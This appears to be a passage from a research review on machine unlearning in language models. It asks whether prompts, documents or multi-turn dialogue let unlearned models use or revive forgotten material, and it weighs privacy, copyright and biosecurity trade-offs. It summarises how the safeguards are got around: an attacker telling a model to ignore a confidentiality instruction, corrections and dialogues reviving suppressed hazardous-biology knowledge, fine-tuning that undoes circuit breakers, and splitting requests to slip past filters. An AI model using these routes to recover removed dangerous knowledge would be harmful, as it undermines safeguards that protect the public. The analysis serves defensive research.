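| Gemma-2B-IT | GradDiff | 0.00 → 0.945 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
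| Gemma-2B-IT | PDU | 0.00 → 0.975 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | SimNPO | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.375 → 0.355 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

The strongest results came from RMU, GradDiff and PDU. With these methods, adding the context term took Gemma from answering no contextual questions to answering nearly all of them, while it still answered almost no direct ones. A model can therefore forget a subject thoroughly, at least as measured by direct questions, and still use documents about it.

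The term also worked on the PISTOL contracts. NPO and UNDIAL reached 1.00 in both experiments. RMU rose from 0.25 to 1.00 on the contracts between companies A and B, and from 0 to 0.80 on those between A and C. Direct scores changed by at most 0.05, which is probably one question. On TOFU, the gains were similar whether the forget set was 1% or 10% of the authors.

Even with the context term added, RMU left Gemma producing broken text when asked for Al-Kuwaiti's name with no passage. The output began "Author Kuwait author author Middle". A retrained model would give a fluent answer, even if it was wrong. Peng and colleagues didn't test harmless questions that share a prompt with forgotten text, so it isn't known whether the term reduces the disruption to those questions.

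The paper describes the method as insensitive to λ_c because several of the six values tried on Gemma worked about equally well. But the best value for RMU was 50 times larger on Qwen (0.5) than on Gemma (0.01), so a developer would probably have to search again for each new model.

### Longer and contradictory passages

Peng and colleagues also tried the context term on Gemma with harder passages. One test used the longer paragraphs written by GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes include redundant or invented details. One question asks which genre Hina Ameen writes in, and the paragraph describes her work on sediments and rock layers without naming the genre outright. For another test, they put the true sentence alongside false ones taken from TOFU's wrong answers. These are the judge scores without and with the context term:

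| Method | Long, noisy passage | One false sentence | Five false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.575 → 0.65 | 0.575 → 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.01 → 0.605 | 0.005 → 0.65 | 0.005 → 0.345 |
| UNDIAL | 0.695 → 0.865 | 0.60 → 0.845 | 0.595 → 0.815 |

The modified RMU got 121 of the 200 questions right on the long passages, far below its near-perfect score on short ones. The passages may account for some of the shortfall, since a generated paragraph can state its intended fact unclearly. Peng and colleagues don't give the original model's score for comparison.

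Leftover memory explains only part of the gap between RMU and the other methods. In these runs, the modified UNDIAL and NPO models still answered 35.5% and 25.5% of the questions correctly without a passage, against 3% for RMU. Assuming each model also got those questions right with a passage, UNDIAL and NPO answered about 80% of the remaining questions correctly when given the passage, and RMU about 59%. Even with the context term, RMU therefore seems to have some damage that one-sentence passages don't reveal.

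A model that had forgotten the authors and picked a sentence at random would score 0.50 with one false sentence in the prompt and about 0.17 with five. The modified RMU scored 0.65, 0.54, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.345 as the number of false sentences rose from one to five. These scores are all 0.15 to 0.21 above random choice, so most of the decline is expected from a model that can read but doesn't remember the authors.

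UNDIAL's score of 0.815 with five false sentences is more suspicious. If the model remembered 35.5% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 0.46. Perhaps it remembered more than the direct questions revealed. The context term may also have taught it which sentences were true, since during training the model saw each question with the true sentence and learned to answer from it. Peng and colleagues present these gains as better use of evidence, but the gains could equally reflect incomplete forgetting. Giving the same prompts to a retrained model would help show which.

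### Does the model still forget?

With most methods, adding the context term made little difference to how many direct questions the model answered correctly. The main exception was NPO, whose score on these questions rose by 0.06 on both Gemma and Qwen, or 12 more correct answers out of 200 for each model.

That figure matches a limit that Peng and colleagues set. To choose λ_c, they considered only values that kept the direct score within 0.06 of the unmodified method's, then picked the one with the best combination of contextual score and utility. NPO's direct score rose by the full 0.06 on both models, and DPO's rose by 0.055. A single rise of this size could be chance, but three make it likely that forgetting became slightly weaker for these two methods. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this can accompany better reading. It may be avoidable, because NPO's direct score rose by only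 0.02 in the runs for the long passages, where they tuned the settings to match the unmodified method more closely.

A bigger problem is that the main contextual test reuses the 200 forgotten questions and passages that the context term trains the model on, so a high score could partly reflect practice on those prompts. Other tests changed only the passages and kept the same questions. The longer paragraphs show that some of the ability carries over to new passages, and in one example the modified RMU also handled a reworded passage and one that gave the author's name in separate clues.

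This matters in practice because a company can't anticipate everything a user will ask. It could write questions about the woman's income record and use them in the context term, but she might ask for a summary or ask whether the figure is before tax. A better experiment would apply the context term to only five of the ten forgotten authors and test whether the model can still read documents about the other five.

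A model could also do well on both kinds of question without having forgotten anything, by using its memory only when a passage is present. This would satisfy both the forget term, which suppresses answers when there is no passage, and the context term, which rewards the original model's answers when there is one. The RMU results suggest that a passage does not fully restore that model's memory, since with full memory it should have picked out the true sentence much more often. For UNDIAL, full restoration remains a real possibility. A simple check would be to keep the instruction to answer from the passage but supply a passage about someone else. If the model still gave the forgotten answer, that answer must have come from memory.

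Peng and colleagues also report no relearning test, in which researchers train an unlearned model on a few forgotten examples and see how quickly the rest come back. The context term could make relearning easier, because it trains the model to keep producing the forgotten answers. Dang and colleagues found that forgotten knowledge came back faster with RNA, their remedy for a different side effect. But a retrained model can also read about the forgotten authors, so the ability to read doesn't show that any knowledge survived. A useful test would train the unmodified, modified and retrained models on the same few examples, then compare how well they recall other forgotten facts.

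### Keeping facts in a database

A model does not need to unlearn a fact that it never stored in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models, now usually called limited-memory language models, on this principle in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They used another model to mark specific facts in Wikipedia text and copy them into a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry links a subject and a relation to a value, for example "Napoleon" and "date of birth" to "15 August 1769".

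During training, the model learns to look up certain facts in a database when the text calls for them and to continue writing from the returned values. The training loss excludes these values, so training does little to make the model memorise them. The developer unlearns a fact by deleting its entry. On TOFU's 5% forget set, this passed the forget-quality test without reducing model utility, and it required neither further training nor the retain set.

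The weights still hold some facts. In the T-REx test, a model completes short statements, and an answer counts as correct if the right word is among its first five predictions. A model with 382 million weights scored 58.1% with its database and 38.5% with the database switched off, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 52.0%. Some of the correct answers given with the database off were probably guessable, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains.

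*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) examined individual deletions in the same 382-million-weight model. Across 12,228 tests with lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. This figure may understate what the weights hold, because Raeesi and Roed made lookups more likely than usual, and a failed lookup returns "unknown", which could discourage the model from answering from memory.

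With lookups enabled, the database was a larger source of leaks. On the original database, accuracy on deleted facts fell from about 46% to 1%. On databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with similar entries, it fell only from about 33% to 14%. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, another entry still gave it as the seat of government. Similarly, deleting the woman's "salary" might leave her "annual income" in place.

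Deleting an entry doesn't change any weights, so it can't scramble the model's activations as RMU does. But the model's lookups could cause a different problem. If the woman pastes in her record and asks what she earned, the model might query the database instead of copying the figure from the record. With her entry gone, the database might return the closest match, which could be someone else's salary. Raeesi and Roed saw this kind of error in another test, which didn't involve a document. After they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model answered New York City, which it had found under "largest city".

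None of these experiments shows how often that would happen with a pasted document. Raeesi and Roed did use prompts they call contextual, but these give only the user's reason for asking, not the answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding ordinary document retrieval to their system and say that long passages are outside its current scope. They also found that small models often struggle to use retrieved text.

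*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser format. Its database holds short stretches of ordinary text, and the model searches it with its own activations instead of a written query. Each entry is linked to its source document, which should make it easier to find and delete everything taken from one person's record. The model still inserts whatever the database returns, so the worry about pasted documents applies here too. The models trained in the paper have up to about 360 million weights. The design requires special training from the start, so it can't quickly be added to an existing chatbot.

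### Separating recall from reading inside the model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a model with a separate memory module, called Engram, that supplies learned information to the rest of the network. When the researchers switched the module off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge and 81% to 93% on tests of reading comprehension. A model can therefore be built so that recall and reading rely largely on different parts of it.

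Switching off the module is not yet a method of unlearning. It removes knowledge about everything, and the remaining scores show that the rest of the network holds some facts too. The model had also never trained without the module, so part of the drop in reading ability may come from its sudden removal. Removing one person's record would require finding it within the module, and Feldman and colleagues point out that learned memories of this kind can't be directly inspected or edited.

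### Telling the model to keep a secret

Retrieval-based unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to stop the model from revealing it. In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add an entry to the retrieval database for each forgotten subject. The entry contains a description of the subject, so that a search will find it, and an instruction to keep the subject confidential. When a user mentions the subject, the retrieval system adds the entry to the prompt and the model refuses to answer.

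The method works with models whose weights the developer can't change. It hid the chosen subjects in over 99% of attempts on GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-2-7b-chat, as judged by GPT-4o. Preparing five subjects took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has the knowledge. When they simulated an attacker who knew the full text of the entry and told Llama to ignore it, the method's success rate fell to about 20%.

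The model can still read, but the instruction may forbid it from using that ability. Wang and colleagues' example instruction for Harry Potter bans "any form of textual description, discussion, or reference", so a model that obeyed it would refuse to summarise a chapter a reader pasted in.

The woman with the income record would have another reason to object. To forget a particular training example, the method copies it into the database so that searches will find it. The company would still have the record she had asked it to delete, and her own request for a summary would trigger the instruction to keep it secret.

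A developer could reword the instruction to forbid answers from memory but allow answers from a document the user supplies. That would take much less compute than retraining, but the model would have to separate its memory from the document's contents while it wrote. Wang and colleagues didn't test such an instruction.

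## Does text in the prompt undo the forgetting?

Text in the prompt can let an unlearned model answer questions about a forgotten subject, but that doesn't always mean the unlearning failed. If the model copies the answer from the prompt or works it out from the text, a model that was never trained on the subject could do the same. Correct answers show that unlearning was incomplete only if the prompt restores access to knowledge that was still in the weights.

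Some studies don't separate these possibilities. For example, Chen and colleagues counted a correct answer as a leak even when their agents could have found it on the web.

### Copying, deriving and remembering

Suppose a bank's chatbot has unlearned the woman's record, which gave her income as £38,000 a year. Someone asks the chatbot what she earns, and the prompt also contains one of these texts:

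| Text in the prompt | How the unlearned model could reach £38,000 | Could a retrained model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Her income is £38,000 a year." | Copying | Yes |
| "She earns £3,000 a month and gets a £2,000 bonus each year." | Deriving | Yes, if it can do the sum |
| "Your last answer was wrong. Try again." | Remembering | Only by guessing |

A researcher can detect remembering by giving the same prompts to a retrained model. Let c be the added text, U(c) the share of questions that the unlearned model answers correctly with it, and R(c) the same share for the retrained model. Then

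Difference = U(c) − R(c)

If the difference is clearly positive, the unlearned model probably used memory that the retrained model lacks. If it is close to zero, the prompt, reasoning and guesswork are enough to explain the answers. A negative difference means the unlearned model uses the prompt less well than the retrained one, which is the damage Peng and colleagues studied.

Suppose a hint raises the unlearned model's score from 5% to 40%. If the same hint raises the retrained model's score from 5% to 38%, nearly all of the unlearned model's gain came from information in the hint. If the retrained model reaches only 8%, most of the gain came from knowledge that remained after unlearning.

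A model that still remembers some of the subject but has become worse at reading documents could score the same as the retrained model, so the comparison can miss both faults. Documents with one altered fact would help reveal the leftover memory.

### The tiger argument

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate ununlearning, the return of knowledge through the prompt, with a toy model that knows six features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. It defines three animals from them:

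- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras, and the concept "cat". If a user explains in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by also removing "big" and "striped", but the model would then get worse at reasoning about zebras.

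Shumailov and colleagues express the general claim roughly as

M(x) ≈ M′(p + x)

where M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one, x is a question about the forbidden subject and p is the text that the user adds. The formula compares only the models' answers, so copying, deriving and remembering could all satisfy it. The tiger example involves deriving.

The argument applies even to perfect unlearning, which usually means matching a model trained without any data about tigers. That model could still learn from the prompt what a tiger is, so an unlearned model that matched it exactly could too.

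The argument doesn't establish how much knowledge comes back. A definition restores only what follows from it and from the knowledge the model kept. For example, nobody can work out where tigers live from the fact that they are big, striped cats. The user also has to know or find the definition first. Shumailov and colleagues make the same argument about a model that has forgotten the word "bomb" but kept its general chemistry. What that model could derive would depend on how much chemistry it kept and how well it could reason. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how much a model could recover.

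The argument does not cover unlearning for privacy. For harmful subjects, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter users' prompts and the model's replies. They expect filters to be imperfect too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

### Models that barely saw the subject

The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* comes close to testing what a perfectly unlearned model can do with a supporting text. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on dual-use biology. The stricter version removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms. A weaker version used a small classifier to restore the harmless documents among those flagged in the final phase of training.

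In one test, the word list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Even so, filtering barely changed the models' general knowledge scores and added less than 1% to the training computation.

O'Brien and colleagues' 1,000 questions about biology abstracts mainly test copying. The scores appear in a bar chart without exact numbers, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book test and only slightly below the unfiltered model in the open-book test.

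The filtered model knew very little about the subject, so it must have taken most of its answers from the abstracts. An unlearned model's good score on a test like this is therefore not evidence that its unlearning was incomplete.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered model kept a small lead because it could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

The open-book test was also easier than a real search, because every abstract contained the answer and nothing misleading. It shows little about deriving, the ability the tiger argument depends on.

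*Position* (2026), which warns that alignment techniques could also serve censors, claims that a model can't generate information missing from its original training unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This claim is too strong if the model can work the information out. A commenter raised this objection in an online discussion that O'Brien started about the filtering work. A capable model might rebuild the missing knowledge from general science, with help from fragments in news stories and fiction. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the general science or weaken the model's reasoning, which is the zebra problem on a larger scale.

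The commenter accepted that language models had so far been poor at this kind of reconstruction. O'Brien and colleagues' models can't show whether that is still true, because they are small and were weaker than other models of their size. Today's best systems reason far better, so they may derive much more from the same prompt.

### Blocking reading on purpose

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which does try to stop a model from using harmful text in its prompt. It adds small sets of weights at several layers and trains them to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text, but to turn the activations at right angles to the original ones on text about the forbidden subject. RMU instead moves the activations towards one random point, but both methods scramble what the later layers receive.

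When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models did poorly on the open-book questions, even though the abstracts contained the answers. Circuit breaking is meant to cause this failure, whereas RMU's similar failure on TOFU was a fault. When circuit breaking works as intended, the model will be worse than a retrained model at using text about the forbidden subject.

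How this affects users with harmless questions is less clear. The models' scores on tests of general ability fell only slightly, but those tests didn't put papers on dangerous biology in the prompt. A doctor might paste in a paper on a virus and ask how many patients took part in the trial. Ling and colleagues' results for RMU suggest that scrambling activations could disrupt the answer, and circuit breaking needs the same kind of test.

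Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses. After O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, the models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking was much easier to undo, and even training on ordinary encyclopedia text made it ineffective. No defence they tested held when they both changed the model's weights and put relevant text in the prompt.

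More recently, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to make a model's ignorance last longer by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. A model of 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This measures how hard it is to put knowledge back into the weights, but doesn't show what the model would do with a medical paper in its prompt. Gradient ascent badly damaged reading on TOFU and might do so here.

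O'Brien and colleagues respond to the worry about supplied text by arguing that the model is likely to add little. Someone who can give a model a search tool that finds dangerous papers could use the tool and read the papers directly.

The reply fits their own test well, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. It is less convincing when the source is hard to understand, because a model that explains a technical paper, translates it or combines it with several others could give a non-expert much more than the search tool alone. Researchers could measure this by comparing people who have only the sources with people who also have a model.

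### Can conversation revive what a model forgot?

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether models remember forgotten material in ordinary conversations. They made Zephyr-7B-β and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (about 8 billion weights) forget the hazardous biology in WMDP. Then they asked the models the four-option WMDP questions and gave them a second chance to answer.

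In one version, a model was told that its first answer was wrong and could not choose that option again. In another, it was asked to reconsider without being told whether it was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The middle column covers only questions that the model first got wrong, so random guessing among the remaining options would score 33%.

| Model | First answer | Second answer, first choice barred | After being asked to reconsider |
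|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 67.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9 | 62.2 | 28.9 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 59.1 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 34.9 | 29.2 |

After gradient ascent or NPO, the models scored no better than chance on the first attempt, then corrected about 60% or more of their wrong answers on the second. They corrected a larger share than the original models did only because the originals had already answered the easier questions correctly.

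Pan and Wang conclude that much of the hazardous knowledge remained in the weights. They are probably right, but 33% is too low a baseline for a model without such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. This strategy should work at least as well on the second attempt, since barring a wrong option can only help. The scores of 59% to 68% are still higher, but a retrained model might also pick up other clues in the options.

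The request to reconsider gives the model no information about biology and doesn't rule out any option. Yet after NPO, Llama changed 26% of its answers when asked to reconsider, and its accuracy rose by almost 23 points. Nearly nine in ten of the changes must therefore have been from a wrong answer to the right one, far more than random guessing would produce. Zephyr, also after NPO, changed only about 1% of its answers when given the same request.

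### When dialogue restores both knowledge and utility

In a second experiment, Pan and Wang held a short question-and-answer dialogue with each model before asking the question that counted. The dialogue was about either hazardous biology or sociology, with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. After each reply, a program confirmed the answer or gave the correct one. These are Llama's scores on WMDP, which measures the suppressed knowledge, and on MMLU, which measures general utility:

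| Test and version of Llama | No dialogue | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, open-ended | Sociology, multiple choice | Sociology, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original | 67.3 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| WMDP, NPO with KL | 25.8 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| WMDP, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| MMLU, original | 57.4 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| MMLU, NPO with KL | 28.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.9 | 35.2 |
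| MMLU, RMU | 55.2 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 60.9 | 61.2 |

After unlearning with NPO, Llama scored higher on both WMDP and MMLU when any kind of dialogue came before the question. Zephyr's scores after NPO depended more on the dialogue's format. A multiple-choice dialogue about biology raised its WMDP score from 25.0 to 35.0 and its MMLU score from 23.6 to 28.3, while open-ended dialogues barely changed either score. After plain gradient ascent, Llama scored close to chance on both tests, whatever came before the question.

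The sociology dialogues are better evidence than the biology dialogues that the model retained knowledge of the forgotten subject. A biology dialogue includes correct answers from that subject, so the model could have learned from them. A sociology dialogue can't teach virology, but a multiple-choice one raised the NPO model's WMDP score by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for the original model.

Still, the improved score was only 33%, which a model could reach without much hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model, which had very little exposure to the subject, scored 35% on a version of the WMDP biology questions that left out the easiest ones to guess. The models differ, so this isn't a precise baseline.

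The NPO models were also performing poorly before the dialogue began. Llama's MMLU score had fallen from 57% to 28%, and Zephyr's from 55% to 24%. By contrast, Dang and colleagues' NPO versions of Zephyr still scored about 56%. Pan and Wang's models seem to have largely lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and practice with the format may have restored some of it. That would explain why knowledge and utility recovered together. A model that forgot the subject more selectively might behave differently.

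With RMU, by contrast, dialogue about sociology brought Llama's MMLU score almost up to the original model's and left its WMDP score close to chance. But after a dialogue about hazardous biology, its MMLU score fell to 23%, slightly below chance. Ling and colleagues saw a similar drop after a single WMDP question. In a long conversation, one early exchange about a forgotten subject could therefore worsen the answers to later, harmless questions.

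RMU's resistance to revival doesn't prove that it erased the knowledge. When Pan and Wang told the RMU version of Llama that an answer was wrong, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, while the original almost always did. Models unlearned more strongly with gradient ascent or NPO also recovered less and stopped responding to corrections. Pan and Wang call this "behavioral rigidity". The RMU models still scored close to 33% when their first choice was barred, so rigidity alone can't explain their results. But scrambled activations could still be hiding the knowledge. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, a model unlearned with RMU recalled most facts about the Challenger disaster when the questions didn't name the disaster.

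Pan and Wang define perfect unlearning by comparison with a retrained model but didn't include one in their experiments. O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models, which would make this comparison much easier. A researcher could unlearn hazardous biology from the unfiltered model, then give the unlearned and filtered models the same corrections and dialogues. The filtered model's scores would show how much a model can gain from clues and practice with the format. Neither released model has been trained to follow instructions as chatbots usually are, so the researcher would first have to train both in the same way or use simpler prompts.

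## When should a model be able to use forgotten material?

A model should be able to use forgotten material that appears in its prompt if the unlearning was meant to erase particular data, such as a private record or a book. If the unlearning was meant to prevent harm, the answer depends on who controls the model and what the user wants done with the text.

Peng and colleagues want unlearned models to keep the ability to use documents on the forgotten subject, but they argue only for what they call "benign but protected" content. A company may have to erase such content from the weights even though users can still legitimately supply it. Shumailov and colleagues, who are concerned with dangerous subjects, conclude that developers must filter prompts and replies however well unlearning works. O'Brien and colleagues think impairing this ability is a useful extra safeguard for models whose weights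 anyone can download, but that keeping it is useful when a company controls access.

A developer could accept all three positions by letting its chatbot read the woman's income record, filtering requests about weapons, and making any model whose weights it releases worse at understanding documents on dangerous biology. The difficult decisions are about documents with both harmless and harmful uses.

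### A person's own record

A woman who has had her data erased from a model may later paste in her income record and ask for help with it. She supplies all the facts, and the model can summarize the record, explain a tax code or add up a year's pay. If the model can't read the record, she loses this help because she exercised her right to erasure, while other customers still get it. Withholding the help does almost nothing to protect her privacy, since she already knows her own salary.

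The risk is greater when someone else, such as a landlord or a former partner, supplies the record. They already have the facts in it, but the model may infer others. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a retrained model a person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people. Deleting that person's data from the training set can't prevent this inference. Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppressing such outputs may be more appropriate.

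Impairing the model's ability to read documents would be a poor substitute, because it would stop the woman from using the model with her own record. A landlord could still switch to another chatbot or, if her name triggers the failure, replace her name with a placeholder.

### What the right to erasure covers

The right to be forgotten comes from Article 17 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or the person may have withdrawn consent, leaving the organisation no other legal ground to use the data. The article doesn't mention AI models, prompts or outputs.

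The company may still have other duties after it removes the record from the weights. Copies may remain in the training dataset, a retrieval database or saved conversations. Controlling what people can see may also matter in its own right. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Google should suppress certain search results in the relevant countries, but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

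An erasure request also doesn't seem to forbid the company from processing the same record when the woman supplies it again. She has chosen to share it this time, and for a new purpose, to get a summary. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if someone objected because their data was used without consent, later inferences about them may be acceptable, provided the training data and the prompt were both processed with proper consent.

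The EDPB (2024), the joint board of Europe's privacy regulators, similarly tells regulators in *Opinion 28/2024* to consider the risks to people whose data helped train a model separately from the risks to people whose data the model processes in use. The woman belongs to both groups. Neither the board nor Bogen and colleagues discuss someone who pastes in data she asked a company to forget, so this reading of the law is an inference.

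Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* explains that the GDPR applies to new personal data processed during deployment, even if the model has been anonymised. The company would therefore need a legal basis for processing the record pasted into the prompt, and the woman might later ask it to erase the saved conversation. If the company trained its next model on that conversation, the new model could learn the salary that the current one was made to forget.

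If the record comes from a database, someone other than the model's developer may be responsible for it. Guidance from France's data protection authority, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), distinguishes a model from the system around it. Whoever adds a database to the system has to handle requests about its contents. If the bank had connected its customer files to another company's chatbot, the woman would have to ask the bank to remove her record. Even if the chatbot's developer made the model unlearn the record perfectly, the bank would still have its copy.

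In *AI and GDPR*, CNIL accepts that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request. A company's obligations depend partly on how sensitive the data is and how much the remedy costs. The guidance describes retraining as particularly expensive and filters as imperfect.

When retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL requires robust filters or other measures on outputs, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. CNIL prefers general rules against generating personal data to simple blacklists. But a filter that removed every named person's salary would also remove the woman's from the summary she requested, even if the model had read her record perfectly. The filter would need an exception for facts that users supply about themselves. The drawback of a blacklist is that the company would have to keep a list of the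 people who had asked it to forget them.

A model that can't read the record could also obstruct lawful uses of it. Article 17 doesn't require erasure where an organisation needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. An employer in a dispute over unpaid wages could therefore have good reason to keep the woman's payslips and ask a chatbot to summarise them.

### A chapter supplied by a reader

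A reader who pastes in a chapter already has the text, whereas a model that recites it from memory may be giving it to someone who doesn't. The model can explain a difficult passage, summarise the argument or translate the pasted chapter. If unlearning stops it from doing so, the reader loses help with a book she may have paid for, and it's hard to see what the publisher gains when she only wants an explanation.

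Other requests could affect the publisher more. A full translation is legally riskier than a short summary because translations are a standard example of derivative works. Bogen and colleagues explain that American copyright holders have the exclusive right to prepare such works.

What the reader does with the result also matters. Bogen and colleagues think that someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be held liable. The same may be true of a reader who translates a chapter for her own use. If she posted the translation online, it could compete with an authorised edition, and courts consider market effects when deciding whether a use is fair.

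If unlearning damages a model's ability to read documents on the forgotten subject, the model can't explain a document to someone for private use, just as it can't produce a translation that competes with the original. Bogen and colleagues point out that none of the unlearning methods they describe can distinguish a transformative fair use from a copy that replaces the original in the market. Courts also struggle to make this distinction.

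Even leaving a work out of the training data may not prevent imitation. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It could still produce something resembling Mickey Mouse, because those images included personal photographs that showed the character.

A publisher worried about close copies might do better to ask for a filter that compares replies with the protected text. The filter could allow a summary but block a near-verbatim chapter. It would make mistakes, since no program can reliably decide whether two works are "substantially similar" in the legal sense. The system would also have to keep enough information about the book to recognise it.

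The publisher has a stronger complaint if the company's own retrieval system fetches the chapter, because the company is then supplying the text. Removing the chapter from the company's database would address that complaint without affecting readers who have their own copies.

### A biology paper supplied by a student or an attacker

Suppose two people paste the same paper on a dangerous virus into a chatbot and ask it to explain the methods. One is a student writing an essay, and the other wants to cause an outbreak. Both already have the text, and their prompts may be identical.

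The model can contribute expertise here by explaining terms, filling in background knowledge that readers need and answering follow-up questions. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a user who has found a recipe for a toxic molecule but can't follow parts of it until a model explains them. The model might instead supply one missing detail that is harmless on its own. An American executive order, since rescinded, addressed models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to make such weapons. A clear explanation could do that even if the paper is public.

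If the model can't read a paper, a student can ask a teacher, but an attacker probably can't ask an expert without raising suspicion. This is a good argument for impairing the model's ability to read about the most dangerous subjects. However, the harm to legitimate users grows quickly as the blocked subject gets broader, because doctors and vaccine researchers need to read about viruses too.

A company that hosts its own model can control access more selectively. It could limit a database of dual-use papers to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but this controls only the text the company supplies. Someone who already has a paper can paste it into the prompt, so the company would also need to filter prompts or replies.

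Shumailov and colleagues point out that an attacker can get past a filter by splitting a forbidden request into several that look harmless, and that a refusal can reveal which recipes are worth pursuing. They also consider teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful tasks. They leave open who is responsible when a user supplies a harmless fact and the model derives something dangerous from it.

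If the weights are public, the company can't require anyone to use its filters or its list of trusted users. Impaired reading does come with the weights, but an attacker can undo it by training the model further.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers may struggle to find good training data on dangerous subjects, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This is a better argument for filtering than for impaired reading. An attacker who can paste in a paper only needs to undo the block on reading, not teach the model the whole subject. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text may be enough, as it was for circuit breaking in the recall tests.

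Impairing an open-weight model's ability to use documents on the subject it forgot would therefore mostly stop people who use the model as they downloaded it. Some of them will have harmful aims and too little skill to retrain it, so the safeguard has some value. But it also affects every honest user who doesn't retrain the model. That may be acceptable for a narrow set of papers on making weapons, but it would be hard to justify for virology as a whole.

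### Where to put the restriction

| Where the restriction sits | What it blocks | Whom it inconveniences | Does it work once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, recall only | Answers from memory | People who ask about the subject without a document | Yes, until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Weights, recall and reading | Answers from memory and from supplied text | Anyone with a harmless document on the subject | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
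| Retrieval database | Text that the system would have fetched | People without their own copy | No, because users can connect their own database |
| Input filter | Prompts that look forbidden | People whose harmless prompts look similar | Only if whoever runs the model adds one |
| Output filter | Replies that look forbidden | People entitled to the blocked reply, such as the woman who wants her own salary | Only if whoever runs the model adds one |

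It makes sense to remove the model's recall of a private record or a copyrighted chapter from its weights, and to delete any unwanted copy from the company's database. Neither step requires the model to lose its ability to read. Filters are less suitable for private records because they may have to store the information they are meant to hide. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once asked people to upload their intimate images so that it could find and remove other copies.

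For dual-use biology on a hosted service, an output filter can be more precise than impairing the model's ability to read about the subject. It could let the model tell a doctor how many patients were in a trial but block help with a dangerous laboratory step from the same paper. An input filter that reacted to the paper would block both requests. An output filter can evaluate what the model adds to the paper, but it can't distinguish a student from an attacker if both need the same explanation.

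Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well a company's restrictions work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.
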